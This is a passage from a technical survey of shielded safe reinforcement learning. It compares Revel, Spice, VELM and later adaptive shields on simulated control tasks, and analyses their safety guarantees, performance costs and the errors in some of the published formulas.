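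*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes removing the shield gradually. At each step the shield is active only with some probability, which falls over time, so the network begins to experience the consequences of its own unsafe actions. Exploration is then no longer verified to be safe, so the method is suitable only for a simulator.

Revel never removes its shield, so a network that relies on it is still safe as long as the worst-case model is right. If the model is wrong and the monitor accepts actions it should reject, a network that never learned to avoid danger is more likely to propose one. A network that relies on the shield may also do badly when the program changes, for example if it learned to propose 0.5 because the old program responds well to that and the new program responds differently. Revel's pseudocode starts each round with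 a fresh copy of the new program, which removes whatever the network learned to suit the old one.

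## How much performance is kept, and at what cost?

The program's safety proof also covers the combined controller, but nothing guarantees that the controller keeps the network's performance. To measure how much it keeps, Anderson and colleagues ran Revel on ten simulated tasks, each with a worst-case model they had built by hand. Anderson's dissertation adds a few details about the experiment.

### Ten tasks and three baselines

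Each task involves one car, robot or pendulum, and a few numbers describe its state. The last two columns of the table give the average number of safety violations per training run for two learning algorithms without a shield.

| Task | Goal | Safety rule | DDPG | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Rock a weak car back and forth in a valley until it can climb the right-hand hill | Stay off the far side of the left-hand hill | 0 | 3.6 |
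| Road | Drive to an end position | Obey a speed limit | 0 | 0 |
| Road 2D | The same, moving in two dimensions | Obey a speed limit | 113.4 | 70.8 |
| Noisy road | Road with random disturbances | Obey a speed limit | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 |
| Noisy road 2D | Road 2D with random disturbances | Obey a speed limit | 107.4 | 0 |
| Side obstacle | Reach a goal | Avoid an area beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 |
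| Central obstacle | Reach a goal | Avoid an area between start and goal | 96.0 | 118.6 |
| Pendulum | Swing a pendulum up until it is vertical | Limit the speed of rotation | 92.4 | 9,906.0 |
| Car following | Stay close behind another car | Don't hit it | 4.0 | 673.0 |
| Car racing | Drive round an obstacle and back to the start | Avoid the obstacle | 4,956.2 | 22.4 |

The table has no column for Revel because Revel's proof rules out violations in every task. On the pendulum, CPO had 9,906 violations in runs of 100,000 steps, or about one every ten steps.

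Training lasted 200,000 steps for the mountain car, 400,000 for the two obstacle tasks and car racing, and 100,000 for the other six tasks. Each algorithm had five training runs per task, each with a different random seed.

DDPG, with its penalty for violations, shows roughly what Revel's network could achieve without a shield, because Anderson and colleagues built Revel on the same DDPG code. CPO represents safe learning methods that lack a worst-case guarantee. The remaining baseline, a static shield, is Revel with the program updates switched off. The baselines had levelled off by the end of training, improving by less than 2% over the last 25 episodes.

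### Revel's performance

Revel matched or beat DDPG in seven of the ten tasks and did slightly worse in two; the published summary doesn't mention the tenth. Revel beat CPO in four tasks, by a wide margin in noisy road and car racing, and did slightly worse in two.

Revel can beat DDPG, even though a shield only takes options away, because DDPG doesn't find the best policy either. In car racing, where Revel did much better, DDPG averaged almost 5,000 violations per run, so it was still hitting the obstacle long after it should have learned to drive round it. Revel also starts with more information: a safe program and a worst-case model. The results on the seven tasks therefore suggest that this head start helped performance at least as much as the shield's restrictions hurt it, but they don't show that the restrictions did no harm.

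Comparison with the static shield is the best test of co-training because both versions start with the same program and train the same kind of network. Updating the program improved performance in four of the ten tasks, by a wide margin in mountain car and noisy road.

The mountain car task shows how a cautious program could limit a network's performance. The engine is too weak to climb the right-hand hill directly, so the car first has to roll up the left-hand hill to get a run-up. The safety rule forbids the car to go over the left-hand crest. If the program keeps well away from that crest, its invariant would exclude the longest run-ups.

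Noisy road resembles the speed-limit example, in which five updates improved the program very little when it learned only from executed actions. The wide margin suggests that Revel's programs can improve faster than the program in that example.

Anderson and colleagues claim no advantage over the static shield in the other six tasks. Some tasks leave little room for improvement. In side obstacle, for example, the shortest path doesn't touch the unsafe area, so even a cautious first program may allow that path.

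Sample runs of the trained controllers show what updating the program can change. In central obstacle, DDPG's path cut across a corner of the unsafe area. The statically shielded robot stayed outside, but its path bent clearly where the shield intervened, while Revel's path went round smoothly. CPO also got round safely in this run. In car following, the static shield slowed the car early and Revel slowed it later, while DDPG and CPO both braked too late and hit the lead car. Anderson notes that the static shield lost some reward by slowing down early.

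These results are encouraging but hard to quantify. Anderson and colleagues published the costs only as curves, so a reader can't calculate what percentage of DDPG's performance Revel kept. Five runs per task are also few for algorithms whose results vary this much between runs. DDPG is also an older baseline, from 2015, and TD3, which corrects some of its known errors, had been available since 2018. Revel might have been further behind a stronger learner without a shield.

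### Training time

For most tasks, searching for new programs took far longer than training the network.

| Task | Network (seconds) | Program (seconds) | Program's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1,900 | 5,315 | 73.7% |
| Road | 954 | 9,401 | 90.8% |
| Road 2D | 1,015 | 19,492 | 95.1% |
| Noisy road | 962 | 12,793 | 93.0% |
| Noisy road 2D | 935 | 25,514 | 96.5% |
| Side obstacle | 4,332 | 27,818 | 86.5% |
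| Central obstacle | 4,365 | 21,661 | 83.2% |
| Pendulum | 1,292 | 113 | 8.0% |
| Car following | 1,097 | 56 | 4.9% |
| Car racing | 4,361 | 15,892 | 78.5% |

Anderson and colleagues report that Revel spends 87% of its time on the program on average, but this figure leaves out the pendulum and car following. The average over the other eight tasks is

(73.7 + 90.8 + 95.1 + 93.0 + 96.5 + 86.5 + 83.2 + 78.5) / 8 = 697.3 / 8 ≈ 87.2%.

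Over all ten tasks it is

(697.3 + 8.0 + 4.9) / 10 = 710.2 / 10 ≈ 71.0%.

Adding up the computing time for the whole set gives 138,055 out of 159,268 seconds, or 86.7%. This is higher than the 71% average per task because the two fast tasks hardly affect the total.

The differences between tasks matter more than either average. In noisy road 2D, the program updates increased training time from 16 minutes for the network alone to more than seven hours. In car following, they added less than a minute. If the table describes single runs with five updates each, each new program took about 11 seconds in car following and an hour and a half in side obstacle. Side obstacle may also be the task where a better program would have helped least.

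Anderson and colleagues attribute the speed of the two fast tasks to their relatively simple safety rules. Simple rules can't be the whole explanation, because the road task has only a speed limit and still took 9,401 seconds. Moving in two dimensions instead of one roughly doubled the time, with or without disturbances.

Engineers pay this cost only during training, not while the finished controller runs.

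### A later rerun

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reran Revel on five of the original tasks, and Revel did much worse than before. The paper's main comparison was with two shields that work differently.

Before accepting an action, model predictive shielding (MPS) simulates what would happen if a simple fallback controller took over afterwards. It accepts the action only if the fallback could bring the machine back to safety, so it does not need an invariant that covers every state the network may enter. The newer dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS) uses the same check but replaces a refused action with the first step of a short plan that is both safe and good for the task. Both methods need an exact, deterministic model, whereas Revel needs only bounds on what can happen.

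The table shows the average return in the last ten test episodes, where higher is better. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over five runs.

| Task | Revel | MPS | DMPS | CPO | TD3 | Revel's interventions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 11.4 ± 34.1 | 85.1 | 81.2 | 9.6 | −30.0 | 4.0 |
| Road | 9.7 ± 16.4 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 0.8 |
| Road 2D | 11.2 ± 16.5 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
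| Side obstacle | −41.6 ± 52.7 | 8.6 | 32.7 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Central obstacle | 9.3 ± 21.1 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 33.0 | −1.2 | 33.8 |

DMPS beat Revel in all five tasks and MPS beat it in four. The exception was central obstacle, where Revel scored 9.3 and MPS −1.8, although according to the accompanying text both methods beat Revel consistently. CPO also beat Revel in four of the five tasks, a much less favourable result for Revel than in the original experiment.

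Revel's large standard deviations suggest that some runs succeeded while others failed. In the road task, for example, three runs at 22.7 and two at −9.8 would give an average of 9.7 and a standard deviation of about 16, close to the published figures. If so, Revel can find a good controller for this task but doesn't do so reliably.

The shield may not have caused these failures. In road 2D it almost never intervened, yet Revel earned less than half the return of the other methods. If the intervention figure covers all of training, something else must have lowered the return, perhaps the learning algorithm or restarting the network from a copy of the program.

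A rerun by developers of a competing method should be treated with some caution because they have more reason to tune their own system than a baseline. Results for the other baselines also changed between the two experiments. For example, in mountain car, CPO averaged 2 violations per episode in the rerun, but only 3.6 per run of at least 1,000 episodes in the original. Still, the rerun is a reason to doubt that Revel reliably matches an unshielded network, even on simple tasks.

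The same experiments support the idea behind Revel that a fallback should pursue the goal as well as safety. In one of the harder tasks, a robot had to pass through gaps in two rotating walls around its goal. With MPS, the fallback kept pushing the robot back out of the first gap, and in most runs it never got further. The shield intervened about 240 times per episode, and the average return was −0.9. With DMPS, the shield intervened 24 times per episode, and the average return was 13.0.

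DMPS achieves this without updating a program, but it needs extra computation while the machine is running. Planning took an average of 0.4 seconds each time the shield intervened, eight times the control period of Jäger's delivery robot. The code was unoptimised, single-threaded Python, so a better implementation could be much faster.

### What newer shields cost

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) tested a shield that learns its model of the machine from data. The shield was tested on ten tasks, including versions of five that were used to test Revel. Its safety guarantee is probabilistic, and some violations occurred early in training, before the learned model was accurate enough.

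The table compares average returns at the end of training. PPO-Lagrangian is a version of the standard algorithm PPO that adjusts its penalty for violations automatically. The numbers in brackets are the measured probabilities of staying safe. For both shields, this probability was 1.000 in all of these tasks.

| Task | Learned-model shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
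| Road | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.9 (0.974) | 22.9 (0.000) |
| Central obstacle | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

The comparison was unequal because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian started with no information about the machine, while DMPS had an exact model of it and ran without disturbances or sensor noise.

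In the road task, the shields caused almost no loss of performance. In central obstacle, the learned-model shield's return was about two-thirds of PPO-Lagrangian's, but PPO-Lagrangian never stayed safe. Part of the difference may therefore come from the safety rule itself, because any safe route has to go around the obstacle.

In the cart-pole task, the controller has to balance a pole on a cart while the cart moves at a steady speed. The learned-model shield earned only a fifth of CPO's return, although CPO stayed safe with a probability of 0.98. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from the shield rather than the safety rule. Goodall's fallback steers the system back towards a resting point, which conflicts with the goal of keeping the cart moving.

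In Hopper, a simulated robot has to hop forward without falling, and it earns a bonus for every step it stays upright. The learned-model shield intervened at every step, so the network contributed nothing. The fallback collected the full bonus of 1,000 for staying upright, which is why the shield seems to lose almost nothing compared with CPO.

Shields can reduce performance much less in small grid worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* trained agents to cross a slippery grid with lava and averaged the results over five runs per setting. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava. The shield helped learning because the agent didn't have to discover the danger for itself.

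A shield can also help when data are scarce. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings, without trying actions themselves. In one comparison, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better on average than the typical unshielded run. With larger data sets, shielded and unshielded agents performed equally well, so the shield did not prevent agents from learning a nearly optimal policy in these tests.

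### Measuring the trade-off

The Hopper result shows why it is not enough to compare the combined controller with an unshielded network. The comparison also needs the program's performance on its own. Let R_f be the return of a network trained without a shield, R_g the return of the program alone and R_h the return of the combined controller. The share of the network's advantage that survives is

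(R_h − R_g) / (R_f − R_g).

In the speed-limit example, suppose the return is the average speed. The program drives at 0.6, an unshielded network could safely drive at 0.99, and the combined controller with the narrow invariant drives at 0.61. This is 62% of the network's speed, but it keeps only about 3% of the network's advantage over the program (0.01 / 0.39). After five slow program updates, the car drives at 0.66, which raises the share of the advantage kept to 15%, measured against the original program. For Hopper, with CPO as the unshielded learner, the share is zero.

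R_h has to come from runs with the shield on. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* defines performance as the return of the shielded system, since that is what acts on the machine. Brorholt and colleagues found that updating a shield could temporarily reduce an agent's reward until the agent adapted. If the shield changes during training, a measurement taken just after an update would therefore overstate the performance lost to the shield.

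The cleanest choice for R_f is the reward from the same learning algorithm, given the same amount of training but no shield. Two papers from 2025 include this baseline. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares PPO with and without a shield, and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* does the same with SAC. However, if the unshielded network breaks the rules, R_f includes reward that no safe controller could earn. Brorholt and colleagues address this by adding an "oracle" shield as a reference, which helps separate the reward lost to the safety rule from the reward lost to an imperfect shield.

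Revel's published results give only some of the values in the formula. Anderson's plots mark the cost of the first program with a horizontal line, so they show how much training improved on it. They omit the cost of the final program alone, so readers cannot tell whether the final network still improves performance.

The intervention rate helps explain a loss of performance, but it can't replace the return as a measure of performance. In the speed-limit example, a network that has learned to aim for 0.61 never triggers the shield, although the shield is the reason it drives so slowly. Anderson and colleagues published no intervention rates, even though their regret bound depends on them. The rerun's 33.8 interventions per episode in central obstacle would be a rate of 17% if the episodes lasted 200 steps, as in the original experiment.

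The intervention rate also depends on the network, because a cautious network rarely triggers any shield. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) therefore tests each shield with timid, greedy and random agents and reports the proportion of actions that the shield allows. These tests make it easier to tell whether a low intervention rate comes from a permissive shield or a cautious network.

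A paper should report computing time separately for verification during training and for the safety check while the machine runs. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, most of the running time goes to a module that estimates unknown properties of the environment rather than to the safety check itself, and the running time grows with the number of measurements per step.

In road 2D, Revel spent 17 minutes training the network and almost five and a half hours on the verified program. In that time, the same computer could have trained 19 more networks. An engineer could have kept the best one, but would have had no proof that it was safe.

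## What if the environment is not known in advance?

Revel needs a worst-case model written before training starts. For a drone with an unfamiliar load or a robot on an untested floor, nobody may be able to write one. Fulton and Platzer's method starts with several models but helps only if one of them is right. Otherwise the machine has to learn a model from data while it trains.

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presents Spice, a system of this kind. Spice keeps the network and checks every action, but it computes a new shield at every step from the current learned model instead of using a verified program and an invariant.

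### Learning the model during training

Spice repeats three steps.

1. The network controls the real machine behind the shield for ten episodes, and Spice records every transition, meaning a state, the action taken there and the next state.
2. Spice fits a model of a single time step to all the transitions recorded so far.
3. The network trains on 70 simulated episodes, in which the learned model stands in for the machine.

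The first round has no model and therefore no shield, so a network with random weights controls the machine unprotected. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues exempt the first policy from their definition of safe exploration. On a real machine, engineers would have to provide some other protection during the first round's ten episodes.

Other systems train a neural network to predict danger directly, but the network may need many unsafe experiences before it is accurate. A model of a single step needs far fewer, because it can learn how braking changes a car's speed from driving on an empty road. Spice then uses this model to calculate which sequences of steps would end in a crash.

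### Working backwards from the safety rule

The calculation uses weakest preconditions, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced for reasoning about programs. A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a required property of its output. If a program adds 1 to x and the result has to be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1. Spice treats the learned model as the program, with a state and an action as its input and the next state as its output.

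The model can be complicated, so Spice first replaces it with a linear approximation around the current state and the network's proposed action:

s′ = As + Ba + c + Δ.

A and B are matrices, c is a vector, and each component of the unknown error Δ lies between −ε and ε. Spice starts with the requirement that the next H states are all safe, where H is the safety horizon. It replaces the last of these states with the formula above, using the most harmful value of Δ, then does the same for each earlier one in turn. The resulting requirement contains only the current state, which is known, and the next H actions.

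Anderson illustrates this with the car on a straight road, for which v′ = v + 0.1a + e and e lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The speed is 0.9, the limit is 1 and the safety horizon is two steps. If a₀ and a₁ are the next two accelerations, the conditions are

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1,

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1.

The first condition simplifies to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and the second to a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. Suppose the network proposes a₀ = 1, which breaks the first condition. Spice looks for the pair of accelerations that meets both conditions and has a₀ as close to 1 as possible. The car then carries out only a₀ from this pair, and Spice repeats the calculation at the next step.

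Anderson gives the corrected action as 0.8, but the stated conditions allow 0.9. If the car accelerates at 0.9 and then brakes slightly with a₁ = −0.1, the sum is 0.8 and both conditions hold. 0.8 is right only if the car can't brake at the second step, so that a₁ can't be negative. The drawing shows the permitted pairs as a triangle, the shape they would have if neither acceleration could be negative, but the example doesn't mention such a limit.

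If the car really could not brake, a₀ = 0.8 could raise its speed to 0.99. The next check would then require a₀ + a₁ ≤ −0.1, which is impossible without braking. So passing one two-step check does not guarantee passing the next. Revel's monitor avoids this problem because every state it allows lies in an invariant, from which the program always has a safe action.

Finding the nearest safe action means minimising a squared distance under linear conditions, which is called quadratic programming. Obstacles make this harder because the safe states no longer form a single convex region. A robot is outside a square obstacle if it is to the left, to the right, above or below. With four possible sides at each step, five steps give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Spice considers only plans that keep the robot on one side for all five steps, so it solves four problems instead.

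This excludes some safe plans, but it doesn't stop the robot from going round the obstacle. A robot near the upper left corner can be both to the left of the obstacle and above it, so it can get there with a plan that stays to the left and continue with one that stays above.

### What the guarantee assumes

Let d be the probability that the real next state is further from the model's prediction than the error bound allows. Anderson proves that the machine is in a safe state after i steps with probability at least

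(1 − d)^i.

With d = 0.001, this lower bound is about 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000. The machine may do much better, since a prediction error does not always lead to an unsafe state. As stated, the theorem covers only the safety horizon, which was five steps in the experiments. The argument extends to longer runs if the shield can find a safe action at every step.

The theorem has three premises:

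1. The linear approximation, with its error bound, contains the learned model's prediction for every action and every state the machine could reach within the horizon.
2. For every state and action, the learned model is accurate to within the error bound with probability at least 1 − d.
3. At every step, some sequence of actions satisfies the shield's conditions.

The second premise is the hardest to justify because it covers states that the machine has never visited. The shield keeps the machine away from danger, so the data contain few transitions from the states where an error would matter most.

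The required accuracy is also very high. For a 99% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps, the formula requires d to be at most about 0.00001. To confirm this rate with 95% confidence, an engineer would need about 300,000 independent test steps with no excessive errors.

Anderson also gives a formula for the error rate that a desired safety level permits, but the formula is wrong. For a 99% chance of safety over five steps, it allows any d below

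1 − 0.99/e⁴ ≈ 0.98,

so the model could be wrong 98% of the time. The theorem itself requires d to be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/5), which is about 0.002. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, but anyone who used the formula to decide when a model is good enough would accept almost any model.

For performance, Anderson and colleagues add two terms to Revel's regret bound. One measures how much the learned model differs from the real environment, and the other measures how much the policy that collected the data differs from the policy being trained. They say that Spice converges to the optimal safe policy under reasonable assumptions, but the bound supports this only if both new terms shrink to zero, along with the sampling bias and the intervention rate.

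### Fewer violations, but not in every task

Anderson and colleagues tested Spice on the same ten tasks as Revel, with nine training runs per task. They compared it with CPO and with a learned safety critic, a neural network that predicts whether an action will eventually lead to a violation. If the critic rejects an action, the policy draws new ones until the critic accepts one. The original code for the critic was not available, so they built their own version, which differed from Spice only in the shield.

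| Task | CPO | Safety critic | Spice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road 2D | 103 | 64 | 41 |
| Noisy road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy road 2D | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Side obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Central obstacle | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Car following | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |

The table shows safety violations during training. Anderson and colleagues report that Spice reduced them by 89% compared with CPO and by 73% compared with the critic, based on geometric means of the ratios in the eight tasks that had violations. A geometric mean multiplies the ratios and takes a root, so a few extreme ratios can dominate it.

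Most of Spice's reduction in violations compared with the critic comes from two tasks. The critic had almost 400 times as many violations as Spice in mountain car and 62 times as many in side obstacle. Without those two tasks, the reduction is only about 8%, and Spice did worse than the critic in three of the remaining six. Spice's advantage over CPO depends less on them. Without them, Spice still had 64% fewer violations, and it was never worse than CPO.

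Anderson suggests two reasons why the critic did better in three tasks. The linear approximation may have been too inaccurate. Also, some actions lead to a violation only after the five steps that Spice checks, whereas the critic is trained to predict long-term danger.

In most tasks, Spice's reward was close to CPO's and about the same as the critic's. But Spice had 1,861 violations in the central obstacle task, which is a poor result for a machine that would break in a collision. If engineers can write a worst-case model, Revel offers a much stronger guarantee.

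### Why looking further ahead can be less safe

Anderson found that lengthening the safety horizon reduced violations in the side obstacle environment, since a longer horizon should catch more dangers. But very long horizons increased violations in mountain car, car following and noisy road 2D.

Spice plans a fixed sequence of actions, so the possible errors in its learned model add up. Suppose the car's speed has to stay between 0 and 1, and the model can be wrong by up to 0.05 per step. After ten steps, the speed could be 0.5 above or below the plan, so only a plan for a speed of exactly 0.5 at that step can guarantee that the car stays within the limits. With a horizon of 11 steps, no plan can guarantee this, whatever the current speed.

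The car is safe, because the program a = 5(0.6 − v) gives v′ = 0.5v + 0.3 + e, which keeps any speed between 0.5 and 0.7 within that range even with errors of 0.05. The program halves any deviation from 0.6 at the next step, which a fixed sequence of actions can't do. Spice replans after every step, but its check doesn't account for this.

If no sequence passes, Spice uses a simple backup controller that can't always guarantee safety. Because the analysis is imprecise, Spice can switch to the backup when the horizon is long, even though safe actions exist. Anderson found that a horizon of five steps worked well in most of the tasks.

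### Verifying a program on the learned model

A verifier can look much further ahead if the future actions come from a rule that responds to the state. Wang and Zhu built VELM on this idea in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*. VELM brings back the verified program that Spice left out and checks it over the whole length of the task.

VELM learns its model by symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. The formulas can contain the four basic arithmetic operations, sines and cosines. For a cart with a pole on it, one formula VELM found is x′ = x + 0.02u, where x is the cart's position and u its speed. VELM adds an error margin wide enough to cover every recorded transition, which turns the formula into a worst-case model.

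The network trains on this learned model, and VELM then derives a program from it. The program has a separate linear rule for each time step:

aₜ = Kₜs + bₜ.

For a 200-step task with four state variables and one action, that means choosing 1,000 numbers. VELM adjusts them to bring the program closer to the network and reduce a safety loss, which measures how far the states the program might reach extend into the unsafe region. The verifier doesn't provide a gradient for this loss, so VELM changes the numbers slightly at random in both directions and compares the results.

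Revel allows only safe programs during its search, while VELM's search may pass through unsafe ones. This is harmless because the search takes place entirely in the learned model and ends only when the safety loss is zero.

The verification produces a sequence of sets S₀, S₁, …, S_H, where Sᵢ contains every state that the program might reach after i steps, and H is now the length of the whole task. At time t, the monitor accepts the network's action if all possible next states lie in one of the sets up to Sₜ₊₁. Otherwise the program acts, using the rule for a set that contains the current state.

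The limit on the index keeps the program from running out of rules. If the machine is in S₃₀ at step 50 of a 200-step task, the program has rules for another 170 steps and needs only 150. The pseudocode applies this limit when the monitor accepts an action but not when it selects the program's rule. An implementation has to apply it in both places, or the program could select the rule for step 190 at step 50 and run out ten steps later.

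Wang and Zhu prove that the machine is safe at step t with probability at least (1 − d)^t, where d is now the probability that the real next state falls outside the set the learned model predicts. The formula is the same as for Spice, but the proof needs fewer premises. The verifier handles the nonlinear formulas without a linear approximation, and the program always provides a safe action. The proof still assumes that the error rate is at most d for every state and action. Like Spice, VELM leaves the first policy unprotected.

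VELM's choice of error margin gives a rough idea of d. Suppose the margin is the largest error among 999 recorded steps. If the next error comes from the same distribution, the chance that it exceeds the margin is 1 in 1,000. So about a thousand recorded steps would justify d = 0.001 on average, which is too high for a useful guarantee over 1,000 steps. These steps would not justify that rate in unfamiliar states, where the errors may follow a different distribution.

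The measured results are much better than this. Wang and Zhu compared VELM with Spice on ten simulated tasks, including six of Revel's, with five runs each. VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps and almost none after the first policy. It also intervened less often in nine of the ten tasks. The table shows some of the intervention rates.

| Task | VELM | Spice |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% |
| Car following | 23% | 78% |
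| Side obstacle | 11% | 70% |
| Central obstacle | 26% | 34% |
| Cart-pole | 12% | 81% |
| Molecular network | 49% | 79% |
| Average of all ten | 17% | 54% |

Spice's shield overrode the network in about half of all steps and still allowed far more violations. Wang and Zhu attribute this to the linear approximation, which can cause unnecessary interventions and miss real dangers. Cart-pole, where Spice had many violations, is highly nonlinear. VELM's rate was highest in the molecular network, a task that starts close to the unsafe region.

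VELM's rewards were comparable to those of an unshielded learner. It also needs less computation than Spice while the machine runs, because it computes the shield once for each policy, whereas Spice solves optimisation problems at every step.

The tests favour symbolic regression because a simulator calculates each next state from formulas, often with exactly the operations that VELM searches through. A nearly perfect model therefore exists, and VELM can find it. A real robot has worn joints, flexible parts and wheels that slip, which a short formula may not describe. The error margin would then have to be wider, and the verifier might not find a safe program.

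### Growing a safe set and certifying it

Updating a shield from data raises a statistical problem. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* addresses it by separating the search for a safe set from the proof that the set is safe.

The goal is a set of states Ω in which some choice of actions keeps the machine inside Ω for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If the environment were known, a computer could find that probability by working backwards. Let pⱼ(x) be the best chance of remaining in Ω from step j to step N, starting from a state x in Ω. Then p_N(x) = 1, and at each earlier step

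pⱼ(x) = max over a of E[pⱼ₊₁(x′)],

where a is the action and x′ is the next state. Outside Ω, pⱼ(x) is 0. States with p₀(x) below 1 − ε are removed from Ω. Their removal can make other states less safe, so the calculation has to run again until Ω stops changing.

When the environment is unknown, the expected value must be estimated from data. The method assumes that this value is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, so ordinary least squares can estimate the unknown weights. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* uses confidence bounds to keep the estimates conservative, especially where data are scarce. It proves that, for a set Ω chosen in advance, every state the calculation keeps is safe enough, with a chosen level of confidence.

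The search uses the data to decide which states to remove, so the final set is not chosen in advance and depends on the same data used to check that it is safe. Suppose a computer tests 20 unsafe sets, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the computer reports only the set that passed, the 5% error rate greatly understates the chance of error.

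The set found by the search is therefore only a candidate that needs separate certification. Fresh data are the natural way to certify it because they did not influence which set was chosen, but collecting them takes time, and the shield changes repeatedly during training. When a shield keeps reusing its data without this extra certification, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* describes the method only as a practical procedure motivated by the theory.

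The method also assumes a finite number of actions and an initial set already known to be safe. That set provides a shield from the first step, when Spice and VELM have none. But someone has to know enough about the machine to specify the set and to choose features that describe the environment correctly.

### When only part of the environment is unknown

Engineers often know what can happen without knowing how likely it is. In a slippery grid world, they may know that a robot can slide into any neighbouring square, but not how often it does. Brorholt and colleagues designed a shield for this case. It assumes a finite number of states and a complete list of possible transitions, and learns their probabilities by counting how often each one occurs.

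The counts give an interval for each probability. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound of 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound of 10% and allows it. The robust shield is safer, but it can block the exploration that would narrow the interval.

Narrow intervals require many trials. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound that Brorholt and colleagues use for one of their estimators, requires about 380 trials to estimate a single probability to within 10 percentage points with 99.9% confidence, and about 38,000 to estimate it to within 1 point. If the action leads to a crash 20% of the time, even the 380-trial estimate would involve about 76 crashes, so the approach is suitable mainly where failures during learning are tolerable or happen in a simulator.

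These intervals contain all the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. If they do, every action that passes the robust shield's normal test leaves the agent some way to stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ, where θ is the risk limit. This doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, because the shield's test doesn't count risks the agent has already taken. With θ = 1%, an agent could take a 1% risk a hundred times, which would give it only a 37% chance of staying safe throughout.

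When no action passes the test, the shield allows the actions whose estimated safety is close to that of the safest one. Early in training, the worst-case estimates may be near zero for every action in a state, so this rule can allow all of them. The robust shield may therefore offer little protection in the states where its estimates are most uncertain.

In other cases, engineers know the equations of motion but not some of the constants. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets an expert design a shield with unknown parameters and specify how the machine should infer them while it runs. The safety proof covers the shield and the statistical inference together, so the resulting probability applies to the whole system. *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses observations to infer hidden properties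 such as friction or the distribution of a robot's mass, and adjusts both the shield and the policy.

The safety requirement itself may also need to change. In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu (2025) adapts a shield by repairing its temporal-logic specification. In two case studies, a mine pump and the Atari game Seaquest, agents with the adaptive shield obeyed all the logical requirements and earned close to the best possible reward. Static controllers often earned much less.

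### Extending the safe region on demand

Even if engineers know the environment, they may not know which states the network's actions would lead to. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's proposed actions to choose which states to verify. The method starts with a program and a small invariant, and tries to extend the invariant each time the monitor would reject an action.

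The verifier follows the program forward from the states that the refused action would have led to. If the program never passes through an unsafe state, and either returns to the invariant or stays within the newly explored states, the verifier adds those states to the invariant. The network can then enter them.

In the speed-limit example, this would work much faster than co-training on executed actions. Suppose the program is a = 5(0.6 − v), its invariant runs from 0 to 0.62, and the network proposes a = 3.5 at a speed of 0.6. The next speed would be between 0.94 and 0.96. From there the program gives these ranges:

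| Steps under the program | Lowest speed | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.940 | 0.960 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.790 |
| 2 | 0.670 | 0.705 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.663 |
| 4 | 0.603 | 0.641 |
| 5 | 0.591 | 0.631 |

The fifth range lies within the old invariant and the fourth range, and no range exceeds the speed limit. The verifier can therefore add all the new ranges to the invariant, and the network may aim for 0.95 straight away. With slow program updates, this would take 34 projections. Maderbacher and colleagues also slightly enlarge the set of starting states before each check, so that the result covers similar proposals.

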